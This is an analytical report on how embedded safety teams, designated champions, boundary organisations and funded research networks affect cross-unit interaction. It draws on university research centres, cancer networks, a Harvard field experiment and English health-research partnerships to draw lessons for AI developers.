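# Whether embedded safety teams and designated champions change how AI developers' units interact

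## What counts as a change in how units interact

AI developers employ safety specialists who test models for dangerous behaviour, study its causes and advise on whether a model is fit to release. Other staff train the models and build products from them, often in separate units with their own managers and deadlines. Companies try to bring the two groups closer by placing safety specialists inside research and product teams, naming "champions" among the engineers, funding joint work with universities and giving outside evaluators access.

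Units interact when people from different units exchange information, work together or alter each other's decisions. If a company moves three safety researchers into the team that trains its next model, or names a safety champion in every product group, the new organisation chart is little help in judging whether interaction has changed. A manager, board member or regulator making that judgement some months later has to look at the contact itself, and ask whether it would have happened anyway and whether it would continue if one or two people left.

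### Four ways to create contact

In a funded collaboration, a government, charity or company pays people from different disciplines or institutions to work in one programme. The shared projects, and the meetings and support staff that the money buys, should bring them into contact. Long, Hibbert and Braithwaite (2016), in *Structuring successful collaboration*, surveyed a cancer network of this type. The network offered hospital clinicians and university researchers one-year project grants, shared databases and help from project officers. Before it existed, its members had mostly worked within their own profession and near their own site.

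A boundary organisation stands between two communities, answers to both and gives them a place to work together. The idea comes from the policy scholar David Guston. His *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (1999) described the technology-transfer office of the US National Institutes of Health as an agent for both the politicians who wanted measurable innovation from public research and the scientists who did the research. In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001), he applied the idea to environmental policy. He argued that blurring the line between science and politics can improve policy but can also destabilise both, and that a boundary organisation is one way to keep the arrangement stable.

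Guston's criteria for a boundary organisation, set out in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000), are fairly strict. The organisation must give both sides opportunities to make and use common objects, such as a model or a standard contract. It must involve people from each side, along with professional mediators, and it must be separately accountable to each side. One of the workshop's cases, by David Cash, concerned the county educators who link farmers on the US High Plains with agricultural scientists. An elected county committee helps set the educator's priorities and can recommend hiring or firing to the state's agricultural college, which employs the educator. An educator who neglects either side therefore risks losing the job. By this standard, a safety office that answers only to a company's chief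 executive is not a boundary organisation, even if it does a lot of mediating.

The concept also works where the two sides are opponents. In *Boundary Organizations*, O'Mahony and Bechky (2008) used interviews and field observation to study four open-source software projects that collaborated with firms committed to proprietary software. The projects set up organisations between themselves and the firms, and these managed governance, membership, ownership and control over production. Much the same questions arise when an AI company lets in an outside evaluator, such as who gets access and who owns the findings.

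An embedded specialist is an expert who works day to day inside a team that has a different main task. Working this closely should let the specialist hear of plans before they are final and let colleagues ask questions without filing a request. The effect depends a good deal on the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's priorities, pay and promotion. A safety researcher who sits with the training team but reports to the head of safety has different incentives from one whose promotion depends on the head of training.

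A champion is already a member of an ordinary team and agrees or volunteers to promote a practice there, usually alongside a main job. Champions know their team's work and people, and are expected to bring the team safety advice and pass early warnings to people outside it. With few added resources, a central team (a specialist group that serves or reviews many teams from outside) can reach dozens of teams through dozens of champions, but most of its contact with each team then runs through one busy person. Companies intend both champions and embedded specialists to be boundary spanners, people whose work carries information between units, though many boundary spanners have neither title.

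### Structure, meetings, joint work, decisions

Four outcomes are easy to confuse when a company describes an arrangement of this kind:

- **The structure exists.** The company has named its champions or moved its staff. An announcement that OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams, for instance, is evidence of this and nothing further.
- **People meet.** Engineers and safety staff attend the same reviews or exchange messages.
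- **People work together.** Each side's work depends on the other's. *Life in the Trading Zone*, a study of an interactive marketing organisation, gives a good description: members of different communities made their work visible and legible to one another, and kept revising and aligning it.
- **Decisions change.** A team alters a training run, adds a test or delays a release, and would not have done so without the contact.

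The cancer network's membership list alone would have been a poor guide to how members interacted or whether their practice changed. The list had 244 members in 2015. Of the 162 who answered a question about contact, 29 had had none with other members or staff. Of the remaining 133, 100 had attended a formal meeting, but only 30 had taken part in a project that the network funded. Long and colleagues also asked for an example of changed practice, and in 33 of the 122 answers the member had no example or could not tell. These are members' own accounts, and informal collaboration went well beyond the funded projects.

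The outcomes also do not always occur in order. A central team with a veto can stop a release without having worked with the engineers, and two teams can collaborate for a year without changing any decision. A changed decision may also be worse than the original. Determining whether interaction makes a model safer requires evidence about the model itself.

### Decoupling

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) is the classic account of the gap between formal structure and work. It proposes that organisations adopt certain structures because law, professions and public opinion treat them as marks of a responsible organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. Earlier theorists had assumed that organisations have departments, posts and programmes because these coordinate work efficiently, but in much of the fieldwork, staff often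 broke the rules and decisions often went unimplemented. Safety is one of the paper's examples. As safety and pollution became public issues, with professions and programmes attached, organisations adopted the programmes.

A structure that an organisation adopts for this reason may fit the work badly, which close inspection would expose. Organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure but letting it have little effect on daily work. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates.

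Decoupling does not require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan expected committed staff to work things out informally behind the official structure, and thought this might be the most reasonable way to get good work from people in an awkward position. Units in a decoupled organisation may therefore interact a lot through friendships and favours. Engineers and safety staff may still talk to each other even if a champion programme turns out to have had no effect.

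Meyer and Rowan also predicted that organisations of this type would keep evaluation to a minimum, so the absence of any evaluation of a champion programme is mildly suspicious. However, the company may have kept its results confidential, or the programme may be new. The article is also theoretical, and does not test its propositions about organisations in general.

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews inside and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or could arise unintentionally. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a second gap, between means and ends, has become more common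 and more consequential. In this case, staff follow the policy faithfully but the goal is not achieved. An example would be a champion who attends every review and completes every checklist without affecting what the company releases. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that scholars of corporate social responsibility should move from asking whether companies carry out such activities to asking what the activities change.

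### How researchers measure interaction

Most quantitative studies count cross-unit ties, meaning reported or recorded working links between two people in different teams, professions or organisations. They often then calculate network density, the share of a group's possible ties that exist.

Researchers can find ties by asking people whom they work with. Long and colleagues gave each member of the cancer network a list of all the others and asked whom they were collaborating with, counting informal help such as advice or a loan of equipment. They also asked whether the two had known each other before joining. In all, 171 people (70%) completed the survey. This method is valuable because it captures informal conversations that leave no written record, but people forget, and they disagree about what collaboration is. Reciprocity, the extent to which both parties acknowledge a tie, was only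 32% after Long and colleagues excluded non-respondents. The network's manager named 151 collaborators, but only 47 members named the manager. Long and colleagues argue that because they defined collaboration so broadly, one person's report is good enough evidence of some interaction. That seems fair for their purpose, but it would be a bad rule for judging a champion programme from the champions' own lists of contacts.

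Joint publications provide a record of interaction that doesn't depend on people's memories. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined authors in the same category. The network was significantly more divided than random versions they made by shuffling the category labels and by rewiring the links, 1,000 times each. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the same-category share rose to 89.7%.

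Co-authorship captures only some interactions. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and their author network excluded everyone with only one paper, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564. The method would miss even more within a company, because a warning at a design review rarely leads to a paper.

Meeting and message records reflect daily work more closely. They are dated, so an analyst can compare the months before and after a reorganisation without relying on anyone's memory. They omit whatever people say in person outside scheduled meetings, and a calendar entry doesn't show that the safety specialist spoke or that anyone listened. Staff can also send more messages if they know that management counts them.

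Interviews are hard to replace as evidence of changed decisions. An interviewer can take one release and ask who objected, when, and what the team did next. But people misremember, and those who run a programme have a stake in its success. It helps to combine methods, as Cash did in the High Plains study with more than 80 interviews, a survey of 220 county agents and a network analysis. The interviews and the survey both suggested that county offices linked farmers and researchers. Even so, Guston and colleagues presented the workshop's cases as a check on whether the concept was plausible, and did not formally test whether boundary organisations improve the flow of knowledge.

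### Would it have happened anyway?

A programme can appear to increase collaboration because the people who joined it were already inclined to collaborate, which is called a selection effect. Engineers who volunteer as champions are likely to care about safety, and some will have friends on the safety team. Managers may also place specialists first in the teams that welcome them. If those teams later have more cross-unit ties than the rest of the company, the difference may have existed before the programme began.

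The cancer network had this problem from the start because its founders built it largely around their existing research contacts. Of the 1,658 ties that members reported in 2015, 987 were between people who had known each other before the network began. The other 671 were new, which is a lot, but Long and colleagues studied only one network, and some of those people would probably have met through other projects over the four years.

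Counting contact between engineers and safety staff before and after champions are appointed cannot settle whether the champions changed it. Contact may rise across a whole company because a major release is near or because something has gone wrong, and an incident is also a likely moment to appoint champions. To account for such shared causes, the researcher can measure similar teams without champions at the same two times and compare how much contact grew in each group. Choosing the teams at random would be better still, because who gets the programme would no longer depend on who volunteers. Even then, the researcher has to track how safety staff divide their hours, because if they neglect the other teams to serve those with champions, the comparison will overstate the programme's benefit.

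### A worked example

In this invented example, a team of ten engineers works alongside a safety group of five, so 10 × 5 = 50 cross-unit ties are possible, of which four exist. An engineer with none of these ties becomes the team's champion and forms a working tie with each of the five safety staff. The champion later leaves the company.

| Stage | Engineers | Possible ties | Existing ties | Cross-unit density |
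|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the appointment | 10 | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| With the champion | 10 | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| After the champion leaves | 9 | 45 | 4 | 9% |

Density more than doubles when the champion takes up the role, and a company could truthfully report that increase, even though no other engineer's contacts have changed. The final density is slightly higher than the first only because the team has lost a person who originally had no ties to the safety group.

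The champion may still have changed how the other nine engineers worked by passing on what the safety staff said. Cross-unit density would not show this, because second-hand advice adds no tie between an engineer and the safety group. An evaluator could find out by asking the nine where they last heard about a safety problem and what they did about it.

Long and colleagues tested the equivalent of the champion's departure by removing the manager, the director and two other staff from the data on the cancer network. Of the 671 new ties, 283 (42%) remained. Members had therefore made many connections of their own, but more than half of the new ties involved at least one of those four people. The researchers warned against leaving all the brokering to one person, whose exit could fragment the network.

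In the invented team, one engineer caused a steep rise in density. Density can also mislead by staying flat when contact has increased greatly. In the cancer network it was 4% in both 2012 and 2015, although reported ties rose from 106 to 1,658. Membership grew from 68 to 244 over the same period, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than membership, in this case from 2,278 to 29,646.

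Telling such situations apart requires repeated measurements, data on named individuals as well as totals, and preferably a comparison group. AI companies' arrangements are recent, and outsiders can rarely examine the meetings and messages involved. This report therefore begins with research centres, hospitals, software-security teams and laboratories, which have used similar arrangements for longer. Researchers have studied these in more detail, for example by surveying the cancer network three times between 2012 and 2015.

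## University research centres and the ties they create

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for research centres that bring experts from different disciplines into one programme, typically for five years. Evaluators tend to judge these centres by their publications and seldom look at whether members started working together. The Center for Dissemination & Implementation at Stanford (C-DIAS), however, has surveyed its members three times about their contacts, beginning before it received any money.

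NIH's drug-abuse institute funded C-DIAS in 2022 to connect research on addiction treatment with implementation science, the study of how to get treatments that work into routine use. The centre tries to create contact by giving people overlapping jobs. It has three research projects and a core of methods experts who serve all three. Some of the experts are also investigators on the projects, and the project leaders belong to the core. Each project and each section of the core takes one or two fellows a year.

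### Three surveys at Stanford

Chokron Garneau, Vermeer and colleagues (2026), who work at the centre, report the surveys in *Building bridges, breaking silos*. In 2020 they surveyed the 25 people who were then preparing the grant application. In 2023, 36 of the centre's 40 members answered, and in 2025 all 49 did (28 faculty and 21 fellows). The researchers asked each member how often they were in contact with every other member and what the two had done together, such as writing a paper or applying for a grant. They counted a tie if either person reported it.

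The study's main result is that "boundary-spanning" ties grew from 21 in 2020 to 80 in 2023 and 180 in 2025. The number of institutions where members worked rose from 10 to 21 to 28 in the same years.

Chokron Garneau and colleagues recorded each member's expertise in four fields, and most members had expertise in more than one. The increase from 21 to 180 covers only ties between members with expertise in implementation science and members without it, and it includes contact as rare as once a year. Ties with at least monthly contact rose from 9 to 52.

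### How much of the growth came from having more members?

In 2020, 19 members had expertise in implementation science and six did not, so 19 × 6 = 114 ties between the two groups were possible. In 2025, the numbers were 42 and seven, so 294 were possible. If the share of possible ties that existed had stayed at its 2020 level of 18.4%, the larger centre would have had about 54 ties. On that basis, growth in membership explains 33 of the 159 extra ties, or about a fifth. The rest came from the rise in the share to 61.2%, but part of that effect also depended on the larger membership, since the same share of the original 114 possible ties would have been only about 70.

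Most of the increase is therefore not just an effect of size, but it rests on very few people. All 180 ties involve one of the seven members without expertise in implementation science, who were each in contact with an average of nearly 26 of the 42 experts. In 2020, the six members without that expertise averaged 3.5 of 19. Chokron Garneau and colleagues don't follow those six individually, so the six may have built up their contacts, or the centre may have recruited better-connected people.

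Recruitment clearly contributed something. Founding members had expertise in an average of 2.0 of the four fields, compared with 2.4 for those who joined between the first two surveys and 3.13 for those who joined later. The researchers coded each person's expertise only once, so the difference cannot come from members learning new fields. Recruiting people who already work across disciplines is a sensible way to build a centre, but it doesn't change how existing members interact.

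Implementation science also had the largest gain. The table gives monthly contact between members with and without expertise in each of the four fields.

| Field of expertise | Ties, 2020 | Share of possible ties, 2020 | Ties, 2025 | Share of possible ties, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation science | 9 | 7.9% | 52 | 17.7% |
| Organisation and financing of services | 22 | 17.5% | 106 | 21.6% |
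| Addiction health services | 36 | 23.1% | 100 | 19.6% |
| Methods and models | 29 | 18.9% | 71 | 11.8% |

The number of ties at least doubled in all four fields, but the share fell in two of them, including addiction health services, which the centre exists to connect with the others.

Joint research shows a similar pattern. Ties between members who had developed a project, applied for a grant or published together rose from 91 to 212, while network density fell from 30.3% to 18.8%. At the original density, there would have been about 342 ties. Keeping that density is a harsh standard, because nobody can write papers with everyone. The average member's number of research partners still rose from 7.3 to 8.8. The 2020 figure was probably unusually high, since the people surveyed were then preparing a grant application together, which counted as joint research.

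The growth from 10 to 28 institutions mostly reflects recruitment, because an institution is counted when the centre recruits one of its staff. Chokron Garneau and colleagues also report that connections between institutions grew from 23 to 297. They describe these as contacts at least monthly, but the members had only 296 monthly ties in total, so it is unclear what the 297 includes.

The centre also depends a lot on its leaders. In 2025 the best-connected member was in monthly contact with 39 of the other 48. The researchers acknowledge that the centre's head has links to everyone, which makes the network look more cohesive. They do not report how many ties would remain without the leaders, although Long and colleagues did so for the Australian cancer network.

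### What the missing comparison leaves open

The 2020 survey is a strength, because many evaluations start only after funding begins. But C-DIAS has no comparison group, so we don't know how much contact the founders would have built up without the grant. They were already planning research together, and NIH was encouraging work that combined addiction and implementation research more generally. A team that applied for the same type of grant and narrowly missed out would have been a good comparison. If its members' contacts had grown half as fast, we could attribute roughly half of the growth at C-DIAS to the grant.

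Another problem is that newcomers bring existing ties into the network. A researcher who joins in 2023 and already knows ten members adds ten ties that the centre did not create. Chokron Garneau and colleagues do not separate these ties from those formed after the person joined.

In Australia, Long and colleagues could separate new ties from existing ones because they had asked members whom they knew before joining. Ties between members who had been strangers before joining rose from one in 2012 to 119 in 2013 and 671 in 2015. The 2013 figure is probably too low, since only 43% of members responded that year, but the pattern suggests that strangers can take a year or more to start collaborating. At C-DIAS, too, the density of monthly contact fell from 22.0% to 19.1% in 2023, when many fellows had just arrived, then rose to 25.2%. An AI company that evaluated a new arrangement after six months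 could easily conclude too early that it had failed.

A randomised trial has a comparison group from the start. Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2018) describe one at the University of Florida in *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs*. They mapped who had published or won grants together between 2013 and 2015, and identified communities of researchers who tended to collaborate. They then paired communities with similar interests and productivity, and randomly assigned one of each pair to the treatment. In each treated community, they chose two investigators who had not collaborated for three years and whose connection would most reduce the number of links separating members, and offered them a financial incentive to work together. If the treated communities later become more productive than their matches, the new connection is a much better explanation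 than it would be in a single centre with no controls.

### Seven cancer centres

C-DIAS and the Australian network are each a single programme. The US National Cancer Institute funded seven separate centres for implementation research on cancer and wanted them to collaborate with each other. Jacob, Korn and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration networks of the implementation science centers for cancer control*, surveyed the centres and the institute's own programme staff in September 2020, when most of the centres were in their first year of funding. Of the 192 people they invited, 182 answered.

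The network had 2,480 ties, or 13.5% of all possible ties, and 33% of them joined people from different centres. The median member had 17 connections inside their own centre and seven outside it. If people had chosen collaborators without regard to centre, roughly four-fifths of ties would have crossed centres, so centre membership still strongly influenced who worked with whom.

On average, 33% of ties crossed centres, but the share varied widely by activity. It was highest, at 48.1%, for developing shared products, such as a survey instrument or a database of measures. It was 31.0% for training and mentoring, 23.5% for scientific publications and talks, 11.7% for planning or conducting research, and 6.0% for reports to practitioners and policymakers. Product development included the initiative's cross-centre workgroups, which gave people from different centres a specific task to work on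 together. Research mostly took place in teams within a centre, many of which existed before the grant.

Jacob and colleagues intended their survey as a baseline and expected cross-centre ties to increase. A later survey would show whether they did, but none seems to have been published. The 33% is therefore a baseline figure, not an effect of the programme.

Some researchers use publication records to study ties over longer periods. *The special sauce of the Cancer Prevention and Control Research Network* reviews a different US cancer network, which has included 19 centres over 20 years and five rounds of funding, and finds that joint publication across centres became denser. This suggests that such ties can outlast a single grant, but the review does not compare these centres with similar ones outside the network.

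Publication networks can also grow large because of how researchers set the boundaries. *Using Social Network Analysis to Visualize Networks in American Indian Health Research* (Hanson, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) started from papers that one research centre had funded, then followed the first authors' co-authors, and those people's co-authors, out to four degrees of separation. This gave a network of 582 authors, many of whom may have had nothing to do with the centre. Only 67 came from the three states where the centre focused its work.

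### Coordination costs

More ties across institutions don't necessarily make the research better. Collaborators have to divide up tasks, keep each other informed and fit around each other's schedules. The time and effort this takes are called coordination costs, and they tend to be higher when collaborators have different employers.

A 2005 study by Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler examined 62 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects whose lead investigators came from more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as the others. Projects whose investigators came from more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced this disadvantage only slightly.

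The main barrier in these projects was between organisations, which is a bit surprising because discussions of "silos" often assume it is between disciplines. Two people from different disciplines at one university at least share an employer and a campus, so they can sort out misunderstandings in person.

Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, followed this up by studying 491 projects. Projects had better outcomes, such as new findings, new tools and trained students, when they clearly divided responsibility for tasks and their investigators shared knowledge. Projects with more universities did less of this coordination and had fewer outcomes. If poor coordination caused the weaker results, a funder could help, for example by paying for a project manager. However, neither study assigned projects to one university or several.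 If groups turn to outside partners for their hardest problems, some of these projects would have done worse anyway.

C-DIAS puts considerable effort into coordination. Its members work at 28 institutions, and Chokron Garneau and colleagues credit regular video meetings, shared workspaces and project-management systems with holding the network together. They did not measure the quality of the collaborations or the results of the research, so they cannot tell from their data whether the wider reach was worth the extra coordination.

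The sociologist Diana Rhoten reached sceptical conclusions about interdisciplinary centres for a different reason. Drawing on a study of US centres, she argued in *Interdisciplinary Research: Trend or Transition* (2004) that some were loose groups of individuals looking for common ground, when they needed to be teams organised around a well-defined problem. A centre like this can have many members and regular seminars without much joint work.

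Branco Ponomariov and Craig Boardman are more positive in *Influencing scientists' collaboration and productivity patterns through new institutions* (2010). They traced the career publications of scientists affiliated with one large, mature university centre and concluded that affiliation raised the scientists' productivity and their collaboration across disciplines, institutions and sectors. Comparing scientists with their own earlier records addresses the concern that centres attract people who have always been good collaborators. It deals less well with timing, since a scientist may join a centre just when they have started to look for new partners.

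These findings are compatible with those of Cummings and Kiesler. A centre can lead its members to write more papers with people elsewhere even if each of these papers takes more work than one written with a colleague nearby. I think the same applies to an AI company, where contact between units is achievable but someone has to do the coordination work that follows.

### A randomised experiment on search costs

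Search costs are the time and effort people spend finding out who would be worth working with, before they coordinate anything. They are hard to separate from coordination costs in most data, because the same circumstances often lower both. For example, *Spatial proximity matters* compares pairs of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who moved into the same building with pairs who never shared one between 2006 and 2014. Sharing a building increased collaboration, but a shared building makes it easier both to meet people and to work with them afterwards.

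Boudreau, Brady and colleagues isolated the first step in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017). They worked with administrators at Harvard Medical School to build an experiment into a real grant competition. The school offered up to $800,000, mostly as pilot grants of $50,000, for new medical uses of advanced imaging. The subject suited the experiment because progress requires expertise in both the scanners and the diseases.

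Researchers who wanted to apply submitted a short statement of interest and then had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. Each night, the organisers randomly assigned participants, 402 in total, to one of four rooms, with 28 to 43 people in a room. For 45 minutes, half of the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around and talked to them, and then the halves swapped. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details of all participants from all three nights. They had about five weeks to apply.

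Boudreau and colleagues then took all of the roughly 26,600 pairs of people who had attended on the same night and checked which pairs appeared on a joint application.

| | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 6,702 | 19,962 |
| Pairs that applied together | 19 | 33 |
| Rate, as the researchers report it | 0.28% | 0.16% |

Spending 90 minutes in the same room raised the chance of a joint application by about 75%. The chance was small either way, because almost all pairs of people at a large institution are not collaborators. Two given members of the medical school's faculty have only a 0.06% chance of publishing together in a particular year. The effect of sharing a room was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital, and only about 1% as large as that of having published together before, which was by far the best predictor.

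The estimate is quite imprecise. At the different-room rate, about 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together anyway, so the result depends on around eight extra pairs. The effect is significant only at the 10% level in the main model. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, but the coefficient and standard error in their table imply a wider one, from slightly below zero to roughly 160%. The experiment is decent evidence that sharing a room made pairs more likely to apply together, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

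A survey of members could not have shown this, even with a perfect response rate, because surveys record the ties that exist. They cannot show whether two people without a tie had nothing to offer each other or never found out that they did. In the experiment, participants in different rooms had the same funding opportunity, deadline and booklet, and could look one another up in a public database of Harvard researchers. Room assignment was random, so selection effects cannot explain the difference. If the result holds, some worthwhile partnerships failed to form because people lacked information that a conversation could provide and the booklet apparently did not.

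The result is less encouraging as evidence about bridging silos, because the effect was concentrated among pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as two cancer researchers. For them, the rate rose from 0.35% to 0.94%. For pairs from different areas, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also found no sign that sharing a room helped pairs made up of an imaging specialist and a clinician more than other pairs, although with so few joint applications they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

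There are other limits:

- The grant rules required at least two people on each application. Participants had a reason to look for a partner that most employees don't have at a company event.
- Even so, 148 of the 224 applications included only one person who had attended. Most applicants chose partners from outside the event, presumably people they already knew.
- Reviewers scored same-room applications no higher or lower than others, so there is no sign that the extra partnerships produced better proposals.
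- All the participants had volunteered, and all worked within one university system. Search costs may be higher between organisations that have less in common.

A joint application also may not lead to finished research. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the 306 participants whose electronic badges had recorded whom they spoke to face to face. Between 2013 and 2018, pairs from the same room published no more papers together, on average, than pairs from different rooms. The estimated difference was −0.007 papers per pair, with a standard error of 0.014.

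Lane and colleagues argue that this average combines two opposite effects. They estimate that a conversation led to about 1.2 more joint papers for pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, and about one fewer for pairs in the same area. Pairs in the same area also cited each other less after talking, which the researchers interpret as competition. It is plausible that people collaborate best when they share some but not all of their knowledge, and this would be good news for engineers and safety researchers. But only 1.9% of pairs were in the partly overlapping group, and the confidence interval for their increase runs from −0.2 to 2.6 papers. I would want to see this result replicated before anyone used it to decide where people sit.

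### What funders and universities rewarded

The funders in these cases paid people to collaborate. Harvard's grant programme would not accept an application from one person. The National Cancer Institute asked its seven centres to identify methods for working across centres, according to *Participatory Logic Modeling in a Multi-Site Initiative to Advance Implementation Science*. C-DIAS is funded through a type of grant that NIH created to connect disciplines. These programmes are not typical of research funding, however. Chokron Garneau and colleagues note that NIH still structures much of its funding around individual investigators and single institutions.

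Universities mostly decide promotions by field. Lane and colleagues point out that departments usually follow fields, and that researchers get their salaries, tenure, offices and laboratory space through their departments. Grants and publications count towards promotion, so a joint paper can help both authors. A centre also needs people to introduce colleagues to each other, advise other teams' projects and maintain shared databases, but it is much less clear who gets credit for this work.

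Even a joint paper may benefit its co-authors unequally. In *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, Cummings (2010) writes that institutions differ in which journals they rate most highly, how they treat first and later authors, and whether they promote people for disciplinary or interdisciplinary work. A statistician and an addiction researcher could therefore do equal work on an article that helps one person's case for tenure much more than the other's.

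Rhoten thought the main obstacle was that universities had not changed their structures and rewards to support interdisciplinary research, even though funders wanted it and many scientists were keen to do it. The seven cancer centres fit that description fairly well. Members collaborated across centres most on shared products, where the initiative had set up workgroups, and much less on the research and publications that count towards promotion. A simpler explanation, though, is that the research teams were already in place when the money arrived. None of these studies compared centres whose members faced different promotion rules, so it remains a reasonable guess that those rules influence who works with whom.

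## English partnerships between universities and hospitals

In 2008, England's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) set out to connect researchers with the doctors, nurses and managers of the National Health Service (NHS), whereas the research centres in the previous section mostly connected researchers with each other. Good research often failed to become part of routine care, and the NIHR hoped closer contact would help.

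The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) set up nine Collaborations for Leadership in Applied Health Research and Care, or CLAHRCs. Each joined one or more universities to nearby NHS organisations. Kislov, Harvey and Walshe (2011) report in *Collaborations for Leadership in Applied Health Research and Care* that the NIHR chose the nine from 22 bids and offered each up to £10 million over five years, which local NHS organisations had to match. The CLAHRCs had to do applied research, put findings into practice and make NHS staff better able to use research.

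A second round from 2014 funded 13 CLAHRCs. Fifteen Applied Research Collaborations (ARCs) replaced them in 2019, but without money for implementation, as Bangar, Mawson and Cooke (2026) note in *An analysis of the contributions of the Collaborations for Leadership in Applied*. Ten new ARCs began in April 2026 with £157 million over five years, according to ARC East Midlands' *National Institute for Health and Care Research awards Applied Research Collaborations* (2025). The total may exceed ten, because the NIHR ran a separate competition for London.

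### Five ways to organise the work

The government gave the first nine CLAHRCs very little guidance on how to organise themselves, so they made different choices. *Balancing exploration and exploitation in transferring research into practice* (Oborn, Barrett and colleagues, 2013) compared them using 106 interviews with directors, managers and other key staff, and described five models. The models are simplified types, and most CLAHRCs leaned towards one and borrowed from others.

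In the most integrated model, NHS staff and patients helped to design the research question, collected data and heard early findings. Working together was expected to bring them into contact with the researchers and make the results more relevant to them. A senior NHS manager was pleased to be included after years of watching from outside. But people disagreed about who owned the data and which kinds of publication to aim for. One team leader said their group worked more closely with the others in the first two years than it did later.

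The broker model left academics in charge of their projects and added knowledge brokers, whose official role was to connect researchers with the NHS. These brokers were NHS staff who spent part of their week with a research team. They learned about its methods, helped write the implementation part of its proposals and took the findings back to their own organisation. For this to work, NHS employers had to give the brokers time away from their usual jobs, and researchers had to take an interest in them. Interviewees described problems with both. Some key people never got the time, and one implementation lead complained that senior researchers weren't "terribly interested" in dissemination.

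Other CLAHRCs kept research and implementation separate. Academics studied topics that they knew they could publish on, while implementation staff helped the NHS to apply existing research, which let them start quickly instead of waiting for new findings. The two sides were meant to connect later, when implementation staff would use their new NHS contacts to spread the CLAHRC's own results. This proved difficult, and after three or four years one team leader said that the two sides had "certainly not worked together".

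The network model started with people who already knew each other, including the many medical academics who also treat patients. They chose research questions jointly, and others were supposed to join through personal contacts rather than appointed brokers. Trust made the network easy to start, but one director found it much harder to expand it beyond fifty to seventy people.

Finally, some CLAHRCs ran everything from the centre. Managers asked hospital executives and clinicians what they needed, set up joint projects to deliver it and checked the data every week. They also organised workshops for teams to learn from one another, so contact was part of the job. Oborn and colleagues thought this model would produce useful local improvements, but that ambitious academics might avoid it because it would offer little freedom and few prominent publications.

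Of the models Oborn and colleagues described, the two that started most quickly, separate streams and existing networks, also required the least contact between strangers. An AI company that wants to show early results from a safety programme may well be drawn to similar arrangements. Oborn and colleagues did not try to rank the models, and interviews alone would be a weak basis for a ranking.

### Evidence on relationships and patient care

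*Learning from the emergence of NIHR Collaborations for Leadership in Applied Health* (Kislov, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 26 evaluations of the CLAHRCs, reported in 37 papers. Four were independent studies that the NIHR had commissioned for a total of about £2.2 million, and each covered several CLAHRCs. The other 22 each covered a single CLAHRC, mostly through interviews and observation.

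The review concluded that the CLAHRCs had led to new relationships between researchers and practitioners. It relied mainly on the project that also produced the five models. The project's final report, *A formative evaluation of Collaboration for Leadership in Applied Health Research* (Lockett, El Enany and colleagues, 2014), combined 174 interviews with surveys of people's working networks in four CLAHRCs. The surveys had only 81 respondents in 2011 and 86 in 2013. People's networks changed between the two surveys, but institutional influences still limited who interacted with whom across groups. The first survey came three years after the CLAHRCs began, so it could not show what contact had been like beforehand.

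Kislov and colleagues found much less evidence about patients, with little data on whether the CLAHRCs had improved care or health and no systematic attempt to assess this. This doesn't show that the CLAHRCs failed, because the review excluded evaluations of single projects, where a change in treatment would be easiest to detect, and many evaluations finished too early to measure health outcomes.

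The NIHR began the second round before any of its four evaluations had a published final report. Early findings may have reached it informally, but its decision to renew the programme is still poor evidence that the partnerships worked. By the time of the review, it had commissioned no further independent evaluations after the pilot round. These decisions only partly fit Meyer and Rowan's prediction that organisations avoid evaluating structures that bring them legitimacy, because the NIHR did pay for serious studies.

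### How early choices became fixed

Lockett and colleagues found that existing relationships and the standing of the people involved "locked in" many CLAHRCs to a particular approach. Founders wrote a bid with people they knew, and their shared view of the problem shaped the CLAHRC's structure and posts. Later recruits had to work within that design.

*Collective action for implementation* (Rycroft-Malone, Burton and colleagues, 2016) followed three CLAHRCs, identified by invented names, between 2009 and 2014. Oakdown's university and health services had good relationships when they wrote their bid. Hazeldean and Ashgrove had fewer historical links and had to build relationships one activity at a time. Across the three cases, where organisational links were weak and people saw implementation as separate from running services, the CLAHRC concentrated on producing research and passing it on,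 and did less research jointly with NHS staff.

In one of the evaluations that the 2018 review summarises, a team led by Harry Scarbrough found that leaders' ideas also affected how researchers and practitioners worked together. Some leaders saw their task as getting good evidence to clinicians, and their CLAHRCs relied on people and activities that linked the two groups. Leaders who wanted to combine research with practical concerns blurred the line between researcher and practitioner much more.

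Existing relationships got projects started but may have discouraged new approaches. They also make evaluation harder, as they did in the Australian cancer network.

The early patterns changed somewhat as CLAHRCs learned from each other. In one CLAHRC, an external advisory review led to concerted action that helped to overcome deep divisions, which the members seem to have been unable to settle on their own.

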